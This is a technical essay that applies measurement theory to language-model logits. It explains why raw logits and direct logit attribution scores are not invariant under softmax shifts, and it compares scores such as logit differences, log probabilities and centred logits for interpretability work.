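# Which interpretability and evaluation metrics stay meaningful under a model's output invariances

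## Background: meaningful statements, logits and interventions

If yesterday was 10 °C and today is 20 °C, the statement "today is twice as hot as yesterday" is true of the Celsius readings but false of the Fahrenheit readings, which are 50 and 68. But the ratio of two temperature changes is the same on both scales. If the temperature rises from 10 to 20 °C in the morning and from 20 to 25 °C in the afternoon, the morning's rise is twice the afternoon's in both Celsius (10 and 5 degrees) and Fahrenheit (18 and 9 degrees).

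The conversion formula, F = 1.8C + 32, explains the contrast. Subtracting one reading from another removes the 32, and dividing one difference by another removes the 1.8. Dividing one reading by another leaves in the 32, which is there only because the two scales have different zero points.

Measurement theory studies when relations among numbers, such as "larger than" or "twice", express relations among the things the numbers stand for. It turns the contrast between the two weather reports into a general criterion. Researchers who study language models have reason to use this criterion, because some of the numbers they report depend, as a Celsius reading does, on a convention that someone could change without changing anything the model does. In interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, they report how far an internal change moved the model's scores for the next word. In evaluation,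 the study of how a model behaves, they report rates, ratings and indices.

### Scale types and the definition of meaningfulness

The usual classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) responded to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had spent seven years on whether human sensations such as loudness can be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens argued that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in the transformations of the numbers they allow. A transformation is admissible if the new numbers represent the same facts as well as the old ones did.

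| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example | A statement that survives them | A statement that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | hardness of minerals | "Quartz is harder than calcite" | "The step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 6 to 7" |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in °C or °F | "This rise was twice that rise" | "Today is twice as hot" |
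| Difference | x → x + b | logarithm of a mass | "A exceeds B by 2" | "A is twice B" |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | mass, length | "Stendhal weighed 1.42 times what Jane Austen weighed" | "Stendhal weighed 150" |
| Absolute | none, except leaving x alone | a count | "Seven people are in the room" | none |

Stevens also recognised nominal scales, on which numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. The difference scale was added later. For example, changing from kilograms to grams multiplies every mass by 1,000, which adds the same constant, about 6.9, to its natural logarithm. Probabilities, like counts, are on the absolute scale because their unit and zero are fixed. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) gives a first sorting of AI measures by scale type. Leaderboard ranks are ordinal, a capability score from a statistical model of test answers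 would be interval, and training time and energy use are ratio.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, use two steps to decide which row of the table a quantity belongs in. The first is to show that the numbers mirror relations among the objects. For rigid rods, the longer rod gets the larger number, and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers. The second is to find which other assignments of numbers would mirror the same relations (uniqueness). For rods, these are the positive multiples of the original lengths, so length is on a ratio scale. If the numbers had to represent only the order of the rods, any increasing function of them would also work. We therefore can't tell the scale type of a column of lengths or model outputs from the numbers alone, without knowing which relations they are meant to represent.

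Louis Narens and R. Duncan Luce later made the classification more abstract and general. One of their ideas was to count how many values one must fix before all the rest follow. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, gives this count as one for a ratio scale, two for an interval scale and no finite number for an ordinal scale. Celsius is an interval scale, so fixing the values for the freezing and boiling points of water determines every other reading.

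A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth value stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. Suppes introduced the idea in 1959, in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness and Three-Valued Logic*, and the formulation by Suppes and Zinnes became the standard one. If a statement involves two scales, such as weight and height, its truth value must stay the same under admissible transformations of each scale separately.

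A meaningful statement, in the technical sense used here, can be false. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) gives the example of a man who says he weighs 1,000 times what he weighed a year ago. His statement is meaningful because changing the unit doesn't change whether it is true. It is false in kilograms, pounds and every other unit.

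The criterion applies to whole statements, not to individual arithmetical operations. Suppes and Zinnes show that "the mean maximum temperature in January was higher than in February" stays true or false when Fahrenheit is converted to Celsius, although computing a mean involves adding temperatures. The truth of "the maxima of Monday and Tuesday add up to more than Wednesday's" can change with the scale. The claim is true for readings of 1, 2 and 2, but if the zero moves so that every reading drops by 1, it becomes false because 0 + 1 does not exceed 1.

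When a statement's truth depends on the scale used, an author can always settle it by naming the scale. If yesterday's maximum was 100 °F and today's is 110 °F, then "today's Fahrenheit reading is 1.10 times yesterday's" is true, while the Celsius readings of 43.3 and 37.8 have a ratio of about 1.15. But the statement then describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units, and no meteorological experiment could show that 1.10 is the right ratio and 1.15 the wrong one.

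### The dispute over permissible statistics

Stevens drew a stronger conclusion from scale types than the criterion itself contains. He listed permissible statistics for each type, allowing medians and percentiles for ordinal data, but means and standard deviations only from interval scales upwards. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which ranks minerals by which scratches which, illustrates his reason. *On Measurement Scales* (2022), a philosophical critique of the received doctrine, compares three minerals of hardness 2, 3 and 4 with three of hardness 3. Both groups have a mean of 3. Replacing every value x with 2 to the power x preserves the order, so the new numbers fit every scratch test as well as the old ones, but the means become about 9.3 and 8.

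Stevens did not insist on his own rule. He conceded that most scales in psychology were ordinal, and that psychologists who averaged them anyway had "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because the practice often gave useful results. Statisticians went further. They argued that their procedures make assumptions about how data are distributed but not about scale types, and that the arithmetic works on any numbers. Designers of statistical software nevertheless began to build Stevens's types into their programs as a guide. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), Velleman and Wilkinson objected that this ignored the old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis.

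Hand argues that the two camps confused what is needed to calculate a statistic with what is needed to interpret it. Following a 1965 paper by Adams and colleagues, he restricts the statements made about a statistic rather than its calculation. A mean can be computed on any scale, but the scale type limits which statements about it are meaningful. On an interval scale, it is meaningful to say that one mean is larger than another, but not that two means add up to a third. Even on an ordinal scale, a comparison of means can be meaningful for some data. Suppose that at every level of hardness, the share of minerals at or below that level is no larger in group A than in group B, and that at some level it is smaller. Then A has the higher mean under every increasing transformation.

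This settles much of the dispute, but two objections remain. One comes from operationalism, the view that a quantity is whatever a stated procedure yields. Hand imagines ten reference rocks numbered 1 to 10 in order of hardness. Each new rock gets the number of the softest reference rock that is harder than it. Other researchers with the same ten rocks can reproduce an average on this scale and use it for prediction. An operationalist does not need admissible transformations, because on this view there is no underlying hardness for other numbers to represent. A researcher who quotes a raw score from a publicly available model could defend it in the same way, since anyone can run the same model and get the same score. This defence works only if the claim is about that score in that model. It does not support claims about how strongly the model favours a word, or comparisons with another model.

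The other objection is that the standard list of types is too coarse. *On Measurement Scales* describes a researcher who knows that the steps of a scale are unequal but also knows that none is three or more times as large as any other. Calling the scale interval would assume more than the researcher knows, while calling it ordinal would discard some of that knowledge, so the textbook rule would forbid sound inferences. This seems right as an objection to choosing from a list of four types, but it does not affect the criterion of invariance, which works with any set of transformations, however irregular.

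A recent part of the dispute concerned the scores used to rate search engines. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) applied the criterion to measures from information retrieval (IR), and Moffat criticized the paper in a comment. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) defended their approach in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, but added that arguing over which measures count as interval scales may hinder progress more than it helps.

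Invariance is a minimum requirement for meaningfulness. If a statement about an underlying quantity is true on one scale and false on another, it cannot report a fact about that quantity alone. But an invariant statement does not necessarily report such a fact either, and Suppes and Zinnes acknowledge in a footnote that their definition may give a necessary but not sufficient condition for meaningfulness. Roberts and colleagues add that a meaningful number may still be useless for the decision at hand.

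Whether a statement about a number is meaningful also depends on what the number is used to measure. Hand gives the example of the amount of food an animal eats. As a measure of food, the amount is on a ratio scale, so "it ate twice as much" is meaningful. As a measure of hunger, it is ordinal at best, because its logarithm would serve just as well and would give different ratios.

### From text to probabilities

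A language model takes a text as input and computes a score for each token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The raw score of token i is its logit, z_i, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

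p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far is "The capital of France is". Let the logits be 5 for Paris, 3 for Rome and 2 for Lyon. Their exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4, which sum to 175.9, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

To produce text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The user can make the draw more or less random by setting the temperature T. The program divides all logits by T before applying softmax, so T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 2 the three probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. At T = 0.5 the probability of Paris rises to 98%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 100%. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

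Researchers often work with the logarithm of a probability, which softmax makes simple:

ln p_i = z_i − ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

Natural logarithms are measured in nats. A difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability, just as a difference of one bit corresponds to a factor of 2. In the example, the log probability of Paris is −0.17 nats and that of Rome is −2.17 nats. The gap of 2 equals the gap between their logits, because the second term of the formula is the same for every token and cancels in the subtraction. Paris is therefore exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable as Rome. Softmax depends on the logits only through such gaps, so interpreting the value of a single logit takes more care than the formula suggests.

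### Inside the model: a sum of contributions

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, a type of neural network with a convenient internal layout. For every token position the network maintains a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, known as the residual stream. It begins as the embedding, a vector that the model learned in training for the token at that position. The components of the network then act on it layer by layer. They are of two main kinds: attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Each component takes the current vector as input, computes an output and adds this output to the stream. After the last layer the vector at a given position is a sum,

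r = e + c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n,

where e is the embedding and each c is what one component wrote.

To compute the logits from the vector r, the model first normalises r to a standard size and then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of Paris is the dot product of the Paris row with the normalised vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A component whose output points along the Paris row therefore tends to raise that logit.

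Because each component adds its output to the stream, an experimenter can alter one component and let the rest of the network run as usual. The simplest such intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. The experimenter sets an attention head's output to zero, or to its average over many unrelated texts, and measures how the probabilities change. If the probability of "Paris" drops sharply, the answer depended on something the head was doing.

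Activation patching is more selective, since it replaces the output with one from a different run. The experimenter runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and stores one attention head's output at the last position. The experimenter then runs the model on "The capital of France is" and replaces the head's output at that position with the stored one. All later layers compute normally on the altered residual stream. Any change in the answer is due to the difference between the head's outputs for Italy and France, and everything the two prompts have in common stays in place.

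Suppose the patch changes the three logits from 5, 3 and 2 to 4, 5 and 2. The probability of Paris falls to 25.9%, and that of Rome rises to 70.5%. The logit of Paris falls by 1, and its logit lead over Rome falls by 3, from 2 to −1. Its log probability falls by 1.18 nats, and its probability by 58 percentage points. All four changes are effect measures, calculated correctly for the same patch, but ranking a hundred heads by one of them may well give a different order from ranking them by another.

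### The test

We can sort such figures the same way we sorted the statements about temperature. We first specify which behaviour counts as the facts, then find the transformations of the model's numbers that preserve this behaviour exactly, and finally check whether the statement keeps its truth value under all of them.

Which statements are meaningful depends on which facts we choose to preserve. If we preserve the probabilities at T = 1, then "the patch lowered the probability of Paris by 58 percentage points" is meaningful, because any transformation that preserves the probabilities preserves their differences. If we preserve only the token that greedy decoding would pick, that statement is no longer meaningful. Dividing all the logits by 2 is then admissible, since the highest logit remains the highest, but the same patch now lowers the probability of Paris by 30 points. "The patch changed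 the answer from Paris to Rome" is meaningful under both choices. Neither choice is correct in general. A researcher who studies a system that always outputs the top token may have good reason to preserve only that token, while one who studies how a model spreads its probability over several answers needs to preserve the probabilities.

In their examples, Suppes and Zinnes show that a statement is not meaningful by finding one admissible transformation that turns it from true to false. Showing that a statement is meaningful requires a proof that covers every admissible transformation. This is usually a few lines of algebra in which the arbitrary constants cancel, as the 32 and the 1.8 did for the two rises in temperature.

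## Which changes to the logits leave a model's output unchanged

If we add 100 to the logits of Paris, Rome and Lyon, they change from 5, 3 and 2 to 105, 103 and 102, but the probabilities stay at 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The same is true of any logits z and any number c that we add to all of them (a shift), because exp(z_i + c) equals exp(c) times exp(z_i):

softmax(z + c)_i = exp(z_i + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c)
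= exp(c) exp(z_i) / [exp(c) Σ_j exp(z_j)] = softmax(z)_i

Adding the same constant to every logit is the only change that leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose two sets of logits, z and w, give the same probabilities. Then the ratio of probabilities for any two tokens i and j is also the same, so z_i − z_j = w_i − w_j. Rearranging gives w_i − z_i = w_j − z_j, so w differs from z by the same amount for every token. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves this for a table of logits with one row per context, where each row can have its own constant.

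### A different constant for every input

The constant c may therefore depend on the input, so the change in one token's logit between two runs is not meaningful. It would be meaningful if c had to be the same for all inputs, because c would then cancel. In the patching example, the logits changed from 5, 3 and 2 to 4, 5 and 2, so the logit of Paris fell by 1. If we add 3 to each patched logit, they become 7, 8 and 5, and the logit of Paris has risen by 2. Adding 3 does not change the probabilities, and the lead of Paris over Rome still falls from 2 to −1. Attribution scores that credit a component with raising a single logit have the same defect.

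Anyone with access to the weights can produce such a shift. Lee and Kondor (2026) point out in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding matrix changes all logits of an input by the same amount. This amount is *a* · *h*, where *a* is the added vector and *h* is the final hidden vector, so it varies with the input. For any two runs whose final vectors are not multiples of each other, we can choose *a* to produce any two shifts we like. We could therefore edit the model so that a given patch "raises the logit of Paris" by 1, by 50 or by −50, without changing any probability.

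In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) made edits of this kind to seven language models and measured the KL divergence between the probabilities before and after. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. For six of the models it was about a billionth of a nat or less, which is rounding error.

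The seventh model, Google's Gemma 4, needed a correction because it soft-caps the logits before softmax. Soft-capping replaces each logit z with s · tanh(z/s), which keeps all logits between −s and s. With s = 30, logits of 5 and 3 become 4.95 and 2.99, so Paris is about 7 times as probable as Rome. If we first add 30 to both logits, they become 24.70 and 24.01, and Paris is only about twice as probable. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore leaves the output unchanged only if we add it after the cap. Researchers who report logits from such a model should state whether they were taken before or after the cap.

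### What survives a shift

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_i) gives

p_i = 1 / Σ_j exp(z_j − z_i).

The differences between logits therefore determine all the probabilities, and can be recovered from them, since z_i − z_j = ln(p_i / p_j). In the example, we can compute the probabilities knowing only that Paris's logit is 2 higher than Rome's and Rome's is 1 higher than Lyon's. A vocabulary of V tokens needs V − 1 such differences.

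A shift therefore doesn't change any quantity we can compute from the probabilities, such as log probabilities, logit differences, KL divergence or the rank of a token. Conversely, any quantity that stays the same under every shift must be a function of the probabilities, because two sets of logits with the same probabilities differ only by a shift.

Shift invariance rules out raw logits, but it doesn't help us choose among the remaining measures. The patch in the example reduces Paris's lead over Rome by 3 nats and its probability by 58 percentage points, and the KL divergence of the patched distribution from the original is 0.79 nats. Adding a constant to every logit changes none of these numbers. If the three measures rank a set of attention heads differently, the researcher has to choose between them based on the question they want to answer.

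### How the choice of behaviour changes the scale

So far we have preserved the model's probabilities at a fixed temperature. If we preserve less, more changes to the logits are allowed and fewer statements remain meaningful. The table lists four choices of what to preserve, each with an example of a change it allows to the logits 5, 3 and 2.

| What counts as the behaviour | Admissible changes to the logits | 5, 3, 2 can become | Scale type | A statement that survives |
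|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities at a fixed temperature | add c to all logits at a position | 15, 13, 12 | difference | "Paris leads Rome by 2 nats" |
| Probabilities, with the temperature left open | multiply all logits by a > 0, then add c | 12.5, 11.5, 11 | interval | "Paris leads Lyon by 1.5 times as much as it leads Rome" |
| Ranking of the tokens | apply any increasing function | 32, 8, 4 | ordinal | "Rome ranks above Lyon" |
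| Token chosen by greedy decoding | any change that keeps the top token on top | 5, 2, 3 | weaker than ordinal | "The top token is Paris" |

At a fixed temperature, the only change that leaves the output probabilities unchanged is adding the same constant to every logit at a position. This constant can differ between inputs. Logits are therefore on a difference scale, and differences between logits at the same position are on an absolute scale. For example, at T = 1, if the logit for Paris is 2 nats higher than the logit for Rome, Paris is always about 7.4 times as probable as Rome.

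If the temperature is left open, the logits can be rescaled without changing the output. For example, if a company halves every number in its model's unembedding matrix and its users halve their temperature settings, the probabilities stay the same but all logit differences are half as large. In the table, multiplying the logits by 0.5 and adding 10 reduces the lead of Paris over Rome from 2 to 1 and its lead over Lyon from 3 to 1.5, so the ratio of the two leads is still 1.5. Ratios can also be compared across inputs, because the factor a, unlike c, is the same for every input. It is therefore still meaningful to say that patching head A reduced the lead three times as much as patching head B, but not that patching head A reduced the lead by 3 nats.

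Training is a good reason to fix the temperature at 1, because it adjusts the weights so that the probabilities at T = 1 fit the text. This makes the setting less arbitrary than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The reason is weaker for claims about a product that people run at another temperature. At T = 0.7, the same lead of 2 makes Paris about 17 times as probable as Rome.

A researcher may care only about the ranking of tokens, for example when a test counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's five highest-ranked tokens. Replacing every logit x with 2 to the power x preserves this ranking, although the leads of Paris over Rome and Lyon become 24 and 28 and their ratio drops from 1.5 to about 1.17. Any other strictly increasing function also preserves the ranking, and the function can differ from input to input.

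Under greedy decoding, we can also swap the logits of Rome and Lyon. The program still appends Paris, so the rest of the text stays the same.

Any change that one row of the table allows is also allowed in the rows below it. A statement about the top token is therefore meaningful under all four choices, so it is safe to report when the choice is unclear. But it is also the coarsest measure, and a patch that cuts the lead of Paris from 2 to 0.1 nats has no effect on it.

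Beyond these four choices, many programs sample from only the k most probable tokens. With k = 2 and T = 1, the output distribution depends on the exact difference between the logits of Paris and Rome, but it stays the same for any Lyon logit below 3.

If "behaviour" includes what the model will do after compression, even a shift is not admissible. Engineers often compress a model by storing each weight in a few bits, which rounds it. Kadav and colleagues subtracted different multiples of the average row from every row of the unembedding matrix of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, then rounded the matrix to 4 bits per weight. Before rounding, all versions gave the same probabilities. After rounding with the simplest method, the KL divergence from the original model was 1.23 nats for the unshifted matrix, 0.81 when they had subtracted the average row once, and 0.35 when they had subtracted it four times.

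### What an outsider can recover

Companies that sell access to a model through an API usually keep the weights and logits private, but some return log probabilities. These are the logits with the constant −ln Σ_j exp(z_j) added to each one, and an outsider doesn't know that constant.

Centring the numbers, by subtracting their average from each, removes the constant. The logits 5, 3 and 2 have an average of 3.33, so the centred logits are 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33. The log probabilities are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17, with an average of −1.84, and centring them gives the same values. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) point out in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that someone who sees only log probabilities can therefore obtain the centred logits, though not the raw ones.

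Statisticians arrived at the same calculation while working with compositional data, such as the shares of different minerals in a rock, where the sample size is arbitrary. Doubling the sample doubles the amount of each mineral, which adds ln 2 to the logarithm of every amount and leaves the shares unchanged. Statisticians usually remove the effect of sample size with the centred log-ratio, which is the logarithm of each amount minus the average logarithm. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) shows that logits, once we disregard shifts, correspond to exactly these coordinates.

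Centring is one of several conventions for fixing the constant. Log probabilities fix it by requiring the exponentials to sum to 1, and we could also set the logit of Rome to 0, which gives 2, 0 and −1. All three conventions describe the same distribution, but the patch lowers the centred logit of Paris by 1.33, its log probability by 1.18 and its logit relative to Rome by 3. Each figure is meaningful as long as the convention is stated.

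The conventions also differ in how much data they require. A logit difference requires the log probabilities of only two tokens, while centring requires them for the whole vocabulary. An API may return only a few per query. OpenAI's API let users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, and Finlayson and colleagues note that this allowed them to work out any token's log probability through successive queries. When they wrote in 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to log probabilities, and it did so for only a handful of models.

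An outsider loses little by not knowing the average logit. The last normalisation step in a transformer puts the final vectors on a sphere, and the unembedding matrix stretches this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse that differs from model to model. Finlayson and colleagues tested whether they could identify a model by checking which ellipse its centred outputs lie on. With four openly available models, the outputs were always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude.

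An undisclosed temperature is a more serious obstacle. If the provider divides all logits by a constant T before computing the log probabilities, the centred values are all scaled by 1/T. An outsider who does not know T can then determine the ratios of logit differences, but not the size of those differences in nats.

### How training sets the mean logit

The mean logit has no effect on the output. The usual training loss is the negative log probability of the token that came next. Adding the same number to every logit leaves this loss unchanged because it depends only on the probabilities, so its gradient never pushes the mean logit up or down. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, infer that other parts of the training procedure can move the mean, such as noise in the updates and weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step.

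They continued to train a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with a loss that mixes its logits with those of an earlier, weaker version. On 200 examples, the mean logit fell by 66%, from 2.87 to 0.97, while the length of the centred logit vector fell by only 0.8%.

This drift affects how we read another result from Chen and colleagues. Their method left the correct token's logit almost unchanged compared with ordinary fine-tuning (36.10 versus 35.88), but the average logit of the other tokens was 57% lower (0.90 versus 2.09). They take this as evidence, though not proof, that the method works mainly by suppressing wrong tokens. But adding 1.19 to every logit of the new model, which does not change its output, brings the wrong tokens' average to 2.09, the same as under ordinary fine-tuning, and the correct token's logit to 37.29. The method then seems to work entirely by raising the correct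 token. The gap between the correct token's logit and the wrong tokens' average does not depend on the constant. It was 35.20 with their method and 33.79 with ordinary fine-tuning, a 4% increase.

Some developers control the mean logit because large logits cause rounding errors. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives the example of eleven tokens, one with a logit of 128.5 and ten with 128. The first has a probability of 14.2%, which falls to 9.1% if the computer rounds 128.5 to 128. Subtracting 128 from every logit would avoid this error, and in exact arithmetic it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

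The mean logit is the dot product of the average row of the unembedding matrix with the final hidden vector. Citing earlier work, Stollenwerk and colleagues attribute a common drift of these rows to Adam, the standard optimiser. They trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates and compared several ways of keeping the logits small:

- Subtracting the average row from every row after each training step kept the mean logit at exactly 0. Penalising the length of the average row kept it near 0.
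- Soft-capping gave negative means, and so did z-loss, a penalty on the square of ln Σ_j exp(z_j).
- With no countermeasure, the mean diverged at high learning rates. Weight decay only made this slightly less pronounced.

We should expect the negative mean logits under z-loss, because the penalty is zero when the exponentials of the logits sum to 1, which makes every logit equal to its token's log probability. The average log probability over V tokens can't exceed −ln V, which is −10.8 for the vocabulary of 50,304 tokens in these experiments. A raw logit from a model trained with z-loss may therefore be close to a log probability, but the same number from a model trained without it could mean something quite different, so differences in raw logits between two models partly reflect how they were trained.

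Subtracting the average row of the unembedding matrix from every row changes neither the probabilities nor the gradients. Two training runs can therefore produce models with the same outputs, one with a mean logit of 0 and the other with a mean far from 0. For claims about a model's outputs, the mean logit is a convention even if training regularly reproduces it, just as the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention even though it is based on the freezing point of water. A study of training stability can still report mean logits, because its claims are about the weights and the arithmetic, and a shift changes both. Lee and Kondor describe a similar freedom one step earlier in the network, where the hidden vectors and the unembedding matrix can change together in ways that preserve every logit but alter cosines and probe directions.

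## Single logits, direct logit attribution and saliency maps

Direct logit attribution divides the credit for one token's logit among a model's components. The model's final vector is a sum of what the components wrote, and the logit is a dot product with that vector, so each component contributes a term of its own. For Paris, the score of component k is

score_k(Paris) = u_Paris · c_k,

where u_Paris is the Paris row of the unembedding matrix (its unembedding vector) and c_k is the component's output at the last position. Apart from bias terms, the scores of all components add up to the logit of Paris. The method needs a single run of the model and no intervention.

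Direct logit attribution needs one approximation, because the last normalisation step divides the residual stream by its standard deviation, which depends on all the components. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) treats this standard deviation as a constant, so that the same factor applies to every component. Below, c_k includes that factor.

Suppose the unembedding vectors are (3, 1) for Paris and (1, 2) for Rome, and an attention head writes (1, −1). The head's score is 3 − 1 = 2 for Paris and 1 − 2 = −1 for Rome. A researcher would conclude that the head promotes Paris and suppresses Rome.

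### Adding one vector to every row

Adding the vector v = (0, 5) to every token's unembedding vector changes Paris to (3, 6) and Rome to (1, 7), so the head's scores become −3 and −6. The head now seems to suppress both cities.

But the edit only adds the same number, v · h, to every logit, where h is the final vector, as Lee and Kondor pointed out. The probabilities stay the same for any h, including one that the network produces after an ablation or a patch. Kadav and colleagues note that this remains true if the model divides its logits by a temperature or adds a fixed bias to each token's logit before softmax. No experiment on the model's probabilities could therefore distinguish the two models, even though the edit changes component k's score for every token by v · c_k. The head's score for Paris minus its score for Rome is 3 in both models.

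The freedom to choose v is large. GPT-2 small, a language model that interpretability researchers often study, has 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs and an embedding, which makes 157 outputs, and its vectors have 768 entries. Unless one of the outputs is a weighted sum of the others, we can find a v that gives every component whatever score for Paris we like on a given prompt, and so puts the components in any order. (GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so we would first have to store a separate copy.)

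Subtracting a clean run from a patched run doesn't solve the problem, because v · h usually differs between the two runs.

The overall level of the logits also varies between inputs in unedited models. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) fits a model's 2,000 highest logits with the formula μ − α ln r, where r is a token's rank. The fit explains about 99% of the variance on average, with a different μ for each context. Adding the same constant to every logit changes μ but not α, so at a fixed temperature we can meaningfully compare the slopes α of two texts, but not their levels μ.

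### Saliency maps

Researchers who study image classifiers encountered this problem earlier. A classifier computes one logit for each class, such as "dog", and applies softmax. A saliency map shows which pixels mattered for the answer. The simplest kind highlights the pixels where the gradient of the class's logit is large, meaning that the logit changes quickly as the pixel changes.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding any function g(x) of the image x to all the logits changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g, but leaves the probabilities and the training loss the same for every image. They concluded that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Direct logit attribution fails for the same reason, with v · h as g.

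The gradient of a log probability does not have this defect:

∇ ln p_i = ∇z_i − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

The gradient of g enters both terms on the right and cancels, because the probabilities sum to 1.

Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated this in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, using VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activations in the upper-left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. Then they drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to locate the object responsible for a prediction.

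The altered network's heatmaps lit up the upper-left corner when they were computed from gradients of the logits, whether the picture showed a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps computed from gradients of the probabilities were the same as before the alteration. The demonstration covers only a few pictures, but the algebra applies to any picture.

Lerma and Lucas make their change without retraining the network or altering its inputs. They also show that further training would not remove the change, since the loss doesn't depend on the added term. Someone could upload such a model to a public repository, and users who checked only its predictions would not notice the change.

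The defect can also affect tests of saliency maps. In the pixel perturbation test, researchers delete the pixels that a map marks as least relevant and measure how much the output changes. If they measure the change in the logit, g affects the test result as well as the map. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy.

They also show that a gradient can be unreliable even if a shift leaves it unchanged. Adding a small, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes the loss by at most ε but can change its gradient by as much as mε, which grows without limit as m increases. Two models with almost identical losses can therefore have very different saliency maps. This does not rule out loss gradients under the test for meaningfulness, because the wave, unlike a shift, slightly changes the loss.

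Tools that take logits as input can have the same problem. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) examines methods that adjust an image model's probabilities to match how often it is right. One of these methods predicts a temperature from the raw logits, so a shift in the logits that doesn't change the original probabilities can completely determine the adjusted ones. One of the paper's two remedies is to convert the logits to a standard form before applying the method.

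### Five scores for one contribution

Several scores avoid the defect, but they give different results. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, and a component adds 1, 1 and 0, making the logits 3, 2 and 0. The probability of token 1 rises from 66.5% to 70.5%. The table gives five scores for the component's effect on token 1. In the last column, the vocabulary has three more tokens, which have negligible probability and whose logits the component doesn't change.

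| Score for token 1 | Survives a shift? | Three tokens | Six tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | no | +1 | +1 |
| Centred logit | yes | +0.33 | +0.67 |
| Logit difference from token 2 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Log probability | yes | +0.059 | +0.059 |
| Probability | yes | +0.040 | +0.040 |

The raw score of 1 is arbitrary. The logit difference is 0 because the component raises tokens 1 and 2 equally, which leaves their relative probability unchanged. The log probability rises only a little because the probability both tokens gain comes from token 3, which had only 9%.

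The centred score is the change in token 1's logit minus the average change over the vocabulary. The average change is 2/3 with three tokens and 1/3 with six, so the score doubles from 1/3 to 2/3 even though the three new tokens don't affect the model's behaviour. If each new token has a logit of −10, adding them changes the log-probability score by less than 0.00001.

### What centring puts in place of the shift

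Centring is a common fix for direct logit attribution. Chen, Plaat and van Stein subtract the average unembedding vector from the target token's vector before computing the scores. Adding a vector v to every row of the unembedding matrix also adds v to the average, so the subtraction cancels it. They explain that softmax determines raw logits only up to a shared constant, and that centring makes the score measure how much a component raises the token's probability.

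The first half of this explanation is right, but the second is too strong, because a centred score can have the opposite sign to the change in the token's probability. Suppose a component in the same six-token example adds 1 to the logit of token 2, subtracts 1 from each of the three irrelevant tokens and leaves tokens 1 and 3 unchanged. The average change is −1/3, so the centred score of token 1 is +0.33. But its probability falls from 66.5% to 46.8%, because token 2 is now as probable as token 1.

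This happens because centring gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, including 141 known "glitch tokens", fragments such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" whose vectors were barely trained. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) found that many of these glitch tokens never occur in a corpus of 9 billion tokens. Each one still counts as much as "the" in the average. A centred score is therefore meaningful, but it compares the token with the whole vocabulary, and few researchers are interested in that comparison.

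We can keep the idea and change the weights. The centred logit, the logit difference and the log probability all have the form

score = Δz_t − Σ_j w_j Δz_j,

where Δz_j is the change in token j's logit and the weights w_j sum to 1. A shift adds the same amount to both terms and cancels. Centring makes the weights equal, while a logit difference puts all the weight on one rival token.

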